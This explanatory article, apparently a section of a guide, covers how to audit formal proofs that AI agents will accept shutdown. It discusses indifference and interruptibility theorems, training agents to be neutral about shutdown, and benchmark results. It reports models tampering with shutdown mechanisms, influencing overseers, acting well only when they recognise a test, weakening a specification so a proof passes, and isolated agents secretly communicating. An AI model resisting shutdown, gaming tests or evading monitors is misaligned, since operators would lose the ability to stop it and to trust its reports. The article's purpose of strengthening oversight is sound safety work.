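| Training produced a policy that scores well on this reward | Run the policy and measure its reward | Only if the environment is small enough to list every state |
| The policy acts as a maximizer would in situations that nobody has tested | No complete check exists | Not for a large neural network |

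Reward code is ordinary software, so engineers can prove properties of it. Such proofs are useful because a formula about real numbers can behave differently once a computer rounds them. In Hudson's design, a small bonus makes accepting shutdown better than refusing it. If the predicted value is 10,000 and the bonus is 0.0001, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum back to 10,000, which erases the bonus. An indifference correction is harder to verify because it depends on the value the agent could expect if nobody pressed the button. Developers would probably have to estimate this with another neural network, and a proof about the code would not show that the estimate is accurate.

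Developers can measure how well a policy scores. In a small grid world, they can calculate the policy's behavior exactly, and a proof assistant could check the result. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) notes that such calculations are practical in its grids but not in larger environments. For a language model, the score is instead an average over a sample of situations.

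A proof about untested situations would need a formal description of every situation the system could encounter and the best action in each, plus an argument that the system's billions of weights produce that action. Nobody can provide these for a large language model today. Nayebi's error bound does not solve this problem, because it assumes a limit on the error in every possible history.

### Different agents with the same training record

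Suppose developers train the toy agent with an indifference correction. In every training run, the chance of a press is 5% and cutting the wire costs a point. The agent learns to leave the wire alone and earns the highest possible score. At least three different policies fit this record:

| Situation | Maximizes the original score | Maximizes the corrected score | Never touches the wire, out of habit |
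|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a press, cutting costs 1 (training) | Works (9.5 against 9) | Works (10 against 9) | Works |
| 50% chance of a press, cutting costs 1 | Cuts (9 against 5) | Works (10 against 9) | Works |
| 5% chance of a press, cutting raises the job's value to 10.1 | Cuts (10.1 against 9.5) | Cuts (10.1 against 10) | Works |

Only the middle column describes the theorem's agent. More training runs like those in the first row would not show which policy the network had learned, but a test with a 50% chance of a button press would identify the agent with the original score.

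In the last row, an agent can pass a test of behavior while failing a test of the modeling assumption. If it leaves the wire alone, it has behaved well, but it isn't the agent in the theorem, which would cut the wire for the extra 0.1. The proof therefore doesn't explain its good behavior or give any reason to expect more of it. An auditor who wants to know whether the proof applies should also test the theorem's unwelcome predictions.

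Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a measure of goal-directedness can show that a system behaves much like a maximizer of some function, but not that the function is the system's own. Clark also considers it an open question whether today's leading systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a reason to worry about which reward function an agent learns. They consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. As Thorstad explains, they assume roughly that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that produces the best performance in training. They also assume that the new situation leads only to states the agent never visited in training, so training doesn't constrain the rewards there.

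An agent that shuts down collects one reward, while an agent that keeps running can return to a rewarding state repeatedly. If all rewards are positive, shutting down can be best only if the "off" state has a higher reward than every state the agent could keep revisiting. Suppose there are nine such states and every ordering of the ten rewards is equally likely. The "off" state then has the highest reward at most one time in ten, so the agent avoids shutdown at least 90% of the time.

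The result depends mostly on the assumption that all the functions are equally likely, and real training may strongly favor some over others. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that experienced the "off" state during training. Developers can therefore avoid this result by training on shutdowns, but they still need evidence that what the agent learns applies to new kinds of shutdown.

### What safe interruptibility proves

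Some theorems describe how an agent learns, which brings them closer to a trained system. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot may learn to stay inside. The interruptions thus change the robot's task, which the operators did not intend.

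Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own choice. A learning method is safely interruptible if the agent's uninterrupted choices still become optimal for the original task in the long run. Whether a method has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, update the value of an action toward these targets:

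Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is the weight on the next step. If a human forces the next action, Sarsa includes the result in its estimate and Q-learning does not.

Suppose an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a corner where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on the main floor, where a human may. When interrupted, it earns nothing for that step and goes back to the corner. With γ = 0.5, the corner is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8, and the main floor is worth 2 without interruptions. If at least half of the attempted interruptions succeed, the main floor is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the corner, while Q-learning still prefers the main floor. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it update with an action its own policy would have chosen, instead of the one the interruption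 forced.

The proofs for these methods depend on conditions that an auditor should compare with the real system:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. A permanent shutdown violates this condition, as does a cut wire that nobody can repair.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For a real agent, this would include the dangerous actions.
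- The interruption mechanism must sometimes fail, so that the agent can keep exploring. On one suitable schedule, the failure rate is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the number of steps, which is still about 7% after a million steps.

The mechanism is also part of the agent's program, not the environment, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the mechanism. Hudson notes that the result requires a world model that contains neither the agent nor the shutdown signals.

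Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee has no deadline, so an agent could avoid interruptions for its first ten years and still satisfy the theorem. Orseau and Armstrong also show that an idealized agent able to learn any deterministic computable environment can be safely interruptible on average over time, but no computer could run that agent.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible, and it cites the original paper on one such method, REINFORCE. Cullen and colleagues trained their language model with a version of REINFORCE. If a submission cites safe interruptibility, the auditor should ask which algorithm will train the agent, since a proof about Q-learning doesn't transfer to a different learning rule.

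### A proof that assumes compliance

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Vincent Conitzer is unusually open about the step from objective to behavior. The proof sketch for this design, in which an AI that escapes a deliberately weak inner sandbox presses its own shutdown button, concludes that people will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. It assumes that for every dangerous level of capability there is a lower level for which four things are true:

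1. An AI at the lower level, or above it, can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. People will test an AI between the two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
3. Given the shutdown objective, that AI will immediately break out and press the button.
4. People will then stop building stronger AIs.

The conclusion follows in a few lines. People would have to test the weaker AI before reaching the dangerous level. The AI would press the button, and they would stop there. Lean could easily verify this argument, but it cannot check the assumption that the AI will press the button, because that is a claim about a trained system.

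Conitzer describes two ways a trained system could fail to match the theorem's agent. An AI previously trained to complete every objective might delay shutdown until it had finished its secondary task. Training might also produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but does so only in the situations its evaluations cover.

Indifference and deference theorems need a similar assumption, but it is easier to miss because a list of hypotheses may not mention it. Their definition of an agent already includes choosing the best action by the stated utility function. An auditor can ask the developers to state the assumption in words: "The trained system will choose as this agent would in the following situations." The developers then have to say which situations they mean and what evidence they have.

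### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Cullen and colleagues tried to train one of these assumptions into real networks. The agent they want has no preference about how long it runs. It picks a run length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. It should keep choosing at random even when the longer run offers twice as many coins, whereas under utility indifference even a tiny bonus would determine the choice.

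Their reward function makes repetition less attractive. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. On run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier on the third run is 0.9 if the agent chose this length both times before, 1 if it did so once, and 1.11 if it never did. An agent that can't remember its choices does best by tossing a fair coin.

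An earlier theorem shows that every policy with the highest expected reward is fully useful and fully neutral. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split between two. Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them on 200 new grids:

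| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The new reward clearly changed the agents and made them more useful on unfamiliar grids. But the theorem requires both scores to be 1, so these agents are not the optimal policies it describes. An average of 0.75 could come from an agent that chooses one length 79% of the time in every grid, or from one that chooses evenly in three-quarters of the grids and always makes the same choice in the others. The second agent would have a firm preference about shutdown in a quarter of its grids.

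A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, came closer. It chose among five written options in a similar coin problem and scored 1.00 for usefulness and 0.97 for neutrality on 1,000 new prompts. The new prompts differed mainly in the coins' values, so they tested only a narrow range of situations.

These scores test the modeling assumption that the agent lacks a preference between lengths of run. Concluding that the agent will shut down safely takes two more steps. Thornley proves that this lack of preference, together with other conditions, implies that the agent acts as though it can't affect when shutdown happens, and he argues that such an agent won't resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues did not directly test whether their agents act this way, leaving that to future work.

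The conclusion was tested on 100 prompts that let the language model influence a human overseer. The ordinary version did so 91% of the time and the version trained with the new reward 47%. The drop is large, but with 100 prompts, 47% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Training had taught the model to choose about evenly between two attractive options, so it may have done the same here.

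A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which can give something up to influence when shutdown happens. Cullen and colleagues report that the new reward cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. The share of prompts where this was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 in Qwen and from 0.53 to zero in Llama.

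The second pair of figures looks much better, but a model that samples its answers will still sometimes act on the less likely choice. An agent that fully satisfied Thornley's condition would never give anything up to gain this influence, as long as the same run lengths remained possible either way. A probability of 0.30 therefore counts against the assumption for these models, even though training moved them in the right direction.

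### Testing responses to a shutdown request

Most other experiments test behavior without reference to a particular theorem. Biyani and colleagues note that in the experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism to finish their task. This is evidence that those models resist shutdown in that setting, but it doesn't test an assumption of an indifference or deference theorem, because the models were not built on such a design.

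The follow-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, removed the resistance by clarifying the instructions. It doesn't claim that the clearer instructions are generally robust, and it allows that resistance could return in a modified environment or appear in a larger sample. The strong effect of wording also complicates applying a theorem about one fixed utility function. If a prompt can change what a model is trying to do, the submission has to specify which prompts the theorem covers.

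*ShutdownMod* also tests behavior, but its design closely matches Carey and Everitt's formal obedience condition. The experimenters imposed the shutdown requests from outside, as the "do" in that condition requires. They made the requests at ten points in each recorded session and in six forms, such as a direct order or a warning about a production failure. The condition requires shutdown with certainty, so one refusal of a genuine request refutes it for that model.

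Passing is weaker evidence than failing. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had no recorded failures in 3,000 trials each on sessions from real developers. If the trials were independent, we could be 95% confident that each model's failure rate was below about 0.1%. But the trials came from only 50 sessions, and if those within a session tended to go the same way, the upper limit would be closer to 6%. Both limits apply only to sessions and requests like those tested.

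Small changes to the setup could matter a great deal. Without the signature tool and a designated operator, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of programming tasks rose from 0.0% to 23.0%, and Qwen 3.8 27B's rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. Some of the increase may be sensible caution, since an unsigned message could come from an attacker. When the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or query result, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen never did. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on genuine requests by making the model easier for strangers to stop.

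Averages also hid changes within a session. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on one benchmark rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end, while Qwen's rate on another benchmark fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. An auditor should ask for results from the stage of work when operators are most likely to use the switch.

These tests counted a stop whenever the model gave the right response. They didn't check whether a running process ended and stayed off. The model also couldn't influence whether the request arrived, so an agent that would talk its operators out of asking could still get a perfect score. The results are therefore weak evidence about indifference, which concerns the motive to prevent or cause a press. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where a model could tamper with it. They also suggest testing models that acquired misaligned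 goals in training, since their own tests covered only goals given in the prompt.

### When a model can recognize the test

Suppose one network always shuts down when the off switch is pressed, and another does so only when it classifies its input as a test. If every test is easy to recognize, both networks will pass them all, however many are run. More tests help distinguish the networks only if the second might misclassify a test as real use.

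Biyani and colleagues used two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. After the shutdown exchange, the estimates averaged 0.95 for one set of benchmark tasks and 0.98 for the other. The average for sessions from real developers was 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of genuine deployment transcripts. Tests built from real work are therefore better evidence, but the shutdown exchange was still a strong clue that the session was a test, since the developer sessions averaged only 0.43 before it. The model under test may also detect different clues from those two models, or none.

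Operators can stop deployed agents often, for ordinary reasons such as maintenance, and record what happens. Shutdown requests would then be less conspicuous, so a model would have less reason to treat one as a test. But routine stops can't show how the model would respond to a rare stop that it expects to be permanent.

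## Deciding who must audit and how far to rely on the result

Most of the work of judging a shutdown proof comes after the proof file passes its checks, and researchers disagree about how much of that work people must do themselves.

### Who should do the reading

A research program called guaranteed safe AI gives the checker a large role. Each AI system comes with a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. If the certificate is valid, people can skip the proof and read just the world model and the specification. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics. On its platform, people audit a small core of formal statements, and AI agents add any number of intermediate theorems that nobody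 has to read.

In *Lean Atlas*, Yanahama and Sannai (2026) want human scientists to take responsibility for the meaning of every relevant definition. In their example, an AI system that translates "3/2 = 1.5" into Lean without specifying the kind of number can end up with whole-number division and the provable statement 3/2 = 1. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) notes that a proof about an agent's intentions doesn't cover the consequences of its actions, which would require a complete model of the physical world. It also criticizes the need to write new proofs by hand for every revision of an agent. AI provers have removed much of this labor, but someone still has to check whether the model fits after each revision.

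Ma and colleagues delegate much of the audit to their AI auditors, but they accept that no formal guarantee can connect a specification to what people meant.

This disagreement is about the definitions, not the proof, which nobody involved wants people to read. It therefore matters how many definitions there are and how familiar their terms are.

### How much is left to read

Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that works out what an auditor needs to read. It starts from a theorem and keeps everything the statement mentions, everything those definitions depend on, and every axiom. It drops anything used only inside the proof of a theorem, because the kernel has already checked that. For "the redesigned agent never cuts its wire", the reading list would include the definitions of the agent, its moves, its scores and "cuts", and would leave out forty lemmas about inequalities that are used only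 in proofs.

They tried the tool on six Lean projects. In one about the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are, the list shrank by 99% on average. In another about XMSS, a digital signature scheme, it shrank by only 27.3%. These are some of the individual theorems:

| Project | Theorem | Items before | Items after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | `MediumPNT` | 309 | 1 | 99.7% |
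| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | `classical_carleson` | 1,963 | 5 | 99.7% |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | `forest_complement` | 885 | 105 | 88.1% |
| XMSS | `tsl_lemma6` | 45 | 22 | 51.1% |
| XMSS | `random_oracle_composition` | 9 | 8 | 11.1% |

The tool treats mathlib and Lean's standard library as trusted and leaves them off the list. A theorem about primes and logarithms can therefore leave an auditor almost nothing to read, since its terms come from those libraries. The XMSS theorems, however, depend on the project's own definitions.

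A shutdown model resembles the XMSS signature scheme. Mathlib doesn't define an off switch or a human operator, so an AI system has to define almost everything in the theorem, and the proof may be as short as the one for indifference.

But the reading list can be short even when the percentage reduction is small. The five XMSS theorems left between 8 and 22 items each, far fewer than the 105 left by one theorem in the Carleson project. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure how long people took, and one item can be much longer than another, but a reviewer could read twenty definitions closely. People who expect a short reading list are probably right about a small shutdown model, but judging each definition may require knowledge of the real machine. The list also grows as the model becomes more realistic. Adding copies, scheduled jobs and a bank connection to the invoice agent's model would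 add definitions, and the tool could remove very few of them.

### What Prove2Me asks of a person

On Prove2Me, a project begins with a human "captain" who wants to formalize a result. The captain's AI agent drafts the main theorem, the definitions it depends on and the milestone lemmas that organize the proof. The captain must then confirm each statement individually, and a moderator reviews the whole project. Once published, the statements cannot change, and agents can start proving them.

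The captain doesn't have to read Lean. A separate AI agent sees the Lean code and its definitions, but not the paper they came from, and translates them back into ordinary mathematics. The captain compares this translation with the original. For a problem about products of whole numbers, the translation made explicit three details that people easily overlook in code: two sets in the theorem need not be related, either could be empty, and the theorem covered a few more starting values than a reader might expect.

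This confirmation is worth requiring because an audit cited by Chen and colleagues found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to their intended meaning. But someone can click to accept a statement without understanding it, so a shutdown reviewer should also record the good and bad agents used to test each definition.

A captain can compare the translation with a published paper. For a new shutdown design, the AI system that wrote the definitions may be the only source for what they should mean, so the comparison works only if the operators have already written down what they need.

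### How well back-translation works

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured a fully automatic version in *claimcheck*. One model translates a formal statement into English without seeing the original English requirement, and a second model decides whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal version removed the last. The program passed verification, but the back-translation exposed the mistake.

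The benchmark contains 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. About a third are harmless rewrites, so a model can't score well merely by noticing that someone has edited the statement. The score is the average of the share of correct statements accepted and the share of wrong ones caught. The tool scored 87.9% on Lean, 91.3% on Isabelle, 88.0% on Rocq and 93.1% on the programming language Dafny. A single model shown the requirement and the formal statement together scored between 79.6% and 84.0%.

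Hiding the requirement from the translator matters because a model that is shown what a statement should mean tends to translate the statement to match. When the translator could see the requirement, the share of wrong statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

An average of the two rates is a poor guide for a safety audit, where missing a wrong definition is much worse than questioning a correct one. Amster and colleagues also tested a single model that saw both texts and a list of harmless rewrites and common mistakes. Its average on Lean was lower than claimcheck's, but it missed fewer wrong statements:

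| Method, tested on Lean | Wrong statements missed | Correct statements questioned |
|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts and the list | 4.1% | 29.5% |
| claimcheck | 11.6% | 12.6% |

At these rates, a reviewer with twenty correct definitions would investigate about six false alarms with the single model and two or three with claimcheck. That is a small amount of work if it means missing fewer real errors, so it would make sense to run both and investigate anything either one flags. The choice may matter less with a stronger model. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 95.6% on Lean in a single call with the list, and adding a back-translation didn't improve this.

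The test statements were short, and many of the errors were crude, such as a negated theorem. Amster and colleagues did not test collections of definitions too long to read in one pass. Back-translation also can't reveal what the requirement leaves out. If the operators ask for "an agent that never cuts its wire", a perfect translation of the wire-only theorem will match their request, and the comparison won't prompt anyone to consider glue.

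### If the AI system chooses the model

An AI system that has to produce a provable design can change the design, the proof or the model. Changing the model may be easiest. If the theorem fails because the toy agent can glue its shutdown button, deleting glue from the model lets the proof succeed. A search that keeps whatever passes the checker will favor models that omit the details that block a proof. Amster and colleagues mention the AlphaVerus project, which tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program because an AI rewarded for verified code would otherwise learn to weaken the specification.

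A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of proposed designs would work in the real environment, and a model written in advance is accurate 70% of the time. In an accurate model, the theorem is provable only if the design works. In an inaccurate model, it is provable half the time, whether or not the design works.

- A working design gets a proof with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.
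- A faulty design gets a proof with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

A proof therefore means that the design has an 85% chance of working. If the AI system can instead try ten independently written models and submit any that gives a proof, a faulty design gets at least one proof with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80, and a working design almost always gets one. A proof then means only about a 55% chance that the design works.

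The reviewer needs to know how the AI system arrived at the submitted file, which may not be clear from the file itself. The simplest protection is to have people who know the environment finalize the model before the search for a proof begins. If the AI system has to help write the model, the developers should keep a record of every version it tried. The versions in which the theorem failed are especially useful because each describes an environment where the design may not work.

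### If the auditor makes the same mistakes

An AI auditor is least useful for catching errors it shares with the system that wrote the proof. If both learned from software manuals that "off" means ending a process, the auditor may approve a definition that ignores scheduled jobs. Amster and colleagues cite research showing that language models favor their own output. In their tests, using Gemini 3.7 Flash as both translator and judge changed the score by at most 1.1 points. But fixed editing rules produced most of the errors in the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how well a model catches errors it would make itself.

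The two AI auditors of the Vero benchmark found 33 and 30 defects, with 25 in common, and this overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population from the overlap between two catches, and the same formula gives 33 × 30 ÷ 25, or about 40 defects. Since the auditors found 38 between them, that would leave one or two undiscovered. But the formula assumes that the auditors' misses are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same kinds of defects, the true number could be much higher.

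Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the auditor. In work by Ma and colleagues, AI auditors test assumptions about existing code by suggesting inputs that might violate them. The researchers' software runs the real code on those inputs, and one violation is enough to reject an assumption. Similarly, if an auditor claims that a payment script survives the "Stop" button, an engineer can check by pressing "Stop" on a copy of the system, and the result won't depend on whether the auditor shares the author's errors.

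A report that the auditor found nothing is much weaker evidence. A reviewer can judge how far to trust it by planting errors of the kind that matter, such as a missing action or a definition of "off" that covers only one process. An auditor that finds six out of ten planted errors has probably missed some of the real ones.

The auditor should also be unable to communicate with the system it is auditing, and an instruction may not be enough to ensure this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and set up their own message board.

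AI systems can do much of the searching and translating, but they should not have the final say on the definitions. The people who will operate the switch should decide what counts as stopping. Engineers who know the machine should confirm that the model's actions and causal links match it, and neither group needs to follow the proof to do its part.

### Multiplying the chances

Once the audit is complete, someone has to decide how much confidence it justifies. Suppose the reviewers estimate these chances, each assuming that everything above it in the list is true:

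- The checker accepted a valid proof: 0.999.
- The definitions express what the operators need: 0.95.
- The deployed environment matches the model: 0.7.
- The trained agent matches the agent in the theorem: 0.5.

The chance that the guarantee applies is the product:

0.999 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

The numbers are only illustrative, but they are useful for deciding what to work on next:

| Improvement | Chance that the guarantee applies |
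|---|---|
| None | 0.3322 |
| Make the proof check perfect | 0.3325 |
| Make the definitions certain | 0.3497 |
| Raise the environment estimate to 0.9 | 0.4271 |
| Raise the trained-agent estimate to 0.8 | 0.5315 |

Another month of proof checking could raise the total by at most 0.0003. The original check was still worth doing, because the total would have been about 0.20 if nobody had checked the proof and it had only a 0.6 chance of being valid.

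The 0.95 estimate for the definitions assumes a careful human audit. It would be hard to defend without one, since the AI auditors used by Ma and colleagues rejected between 39% and 54% of AI-written specifications. The trained-agent estimate is the hardest to justify because there is no standard test for it. Reviewers should therefore try a range of values, such as 0.2 to 0.8, which gives totals from 0.13 to 0.53.

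Multiplying the estimates works only because each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If four specialists had each estimated one condition on its own, the same numbers would be consistent with any overall probability from 0.149 to 0.5. It would be close to 0.5 if the failures tend to occur together, and 0.149 if they never do.

A total of 0.33 means there is a 67% chance that the operators can learn nothing reliable about this agent from the proof. That is not the chance that the agent resists shutdown, because an agent can behave well without the guarantee, like the one that leaves its wire alone out of habit.

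To estimate the chance of good behavior, the reviewers need a separate figure for the cases where the guarantee fails. Suppose other evidence suggests that the agent would accept shutdown in 90% of those cases. If the theorem really does rule out resistance, the overall chance is

0.33 + 0.67 × 0.9 ≈ 0.93

If 90% was also the estimate before anyone had a proof, the proof has cut the chance of resistance from 10% to about 7%, which is worthwhile but far from a guarantee. The improvement would be smaller if the reasons for the failure made resistance more likely, for example if the agent had learned a goal that its developers never intended.

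### What a proof adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and examines how it could apply to advanced AI. The developer divides a claim into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each.

For the invoice agent, the main claim might be "no payment leaves more than one second after the manager clicks 'Stop'". Several smaller claims could support it:

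1. The central service cancels the payment key within a second of the click.
2. The bank rejects any payment without a valid key.
3. The agent has no incentive to interfere with the click, the service or the bank connection.
4. A monitor detects any payment that leaves after a stop, and a daily limit restricts the loss.

A checked indifference or deference proof supports only the third claim, and only together with evidence about the environment and the trained agent. It is not evidence of how fast the service responds. The developer should attach the four estimates to that claim, so that nobody judges the strength of the whole case by the label "machine-checked".

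Reviewers can test whether the case depends too heavily on the proof by removing the proof and seeing what remains. Suppose the payment cutoff fails 1% of the time if the agent leaves it alone and 50% of the time if the agent tries to defeat it. With a 10% chance that the agent tries, the cutoff fails about 5.9% of the time. The proof lowers the chance of an attempt to about 7%, which reduces failures to 4.3%. Strengthening the cutoff so that an attempt succeeds only 5% of the time would reduce failures to 1.4% without any proof. Doing both gives 1.3%, so in this example the money would be better spent on the cutoff than on the proof.

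On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. The guidelines combine alignment training with containment and monitoring. They do not cover how a model is used after training, inside or outside the company.

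A shutdown proof would belong mainly under alignment, because it concerns what the agent has reason to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases as a process and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company does not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A company following this approach should not replace containment with a shutdown proof.

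After deployment, models have wider access, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and other controls. A shutdown proof would then matter more, but the environment would also be harder to model. The invoice agent's environment is much easier to describe when the agent runs in a sandbox than when it can use email, the web and a bank account. A safety case from training therefore can't carry over to deployment without fresh evidence for the environment estimate, and for the trained-agent estimate too if the developers train the model further.

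### Keeping the stop outside the agent

An international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 produced guidance on managing AI agents. Under its principle of interruptibility, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. Developers should build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the system that runs it.

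A capable agent may resist or get around a shutdown to preserve its goals. If stopping depends on the agent deciding to comply, a wrong goal can cause it both to behave badly and to resist being stopped. An external mechanism can still work when the trained agent doesn't match the theorem, which is also why Carey recommended a separate shutdown module. The external stop does not depend on the 0.5 in the chain of estimates.

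OpenAI has built a control of this kind, called Control Room. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says Control Room can stop a research workload from producing further model output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research projects do not have to build their own.

Such a mechanism still needs an audit, since scheduled scripts could keep running after it stops the agent. The Singapore guidance therefore makes whoever controls the environment responsible for stopping the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects. Perez raises a related problem with legal powers to stop AI systems, which is that several companies may control different parts of one system, so a stop in one place can leave the activity running elsewhere.

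The agent's motives still matter when there is an external stop. A weak agent may be unable to interfere with a separate control system, but a more capable one might find a way. A shutdown proof, if it applies, limits what the agent would gain by interfering, in addition to the stop's limits on what the agent can do. The two are most useful together if the same mistake can't defeat both. For example, if the developers overlook a network connection in both the stop's design and the formal model, the proof offers no protection against an agent that uses that connection.

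A shutdown design also depends on someone pressing the stop button. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. People passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee arrived. He died ten days later. A theorem about what an agent does after the button is pressed doesn't show that anyone will press it. The safety case should therefore name the people who may stop the agent, the evidence they need before doing so, and who takes over when they are away.
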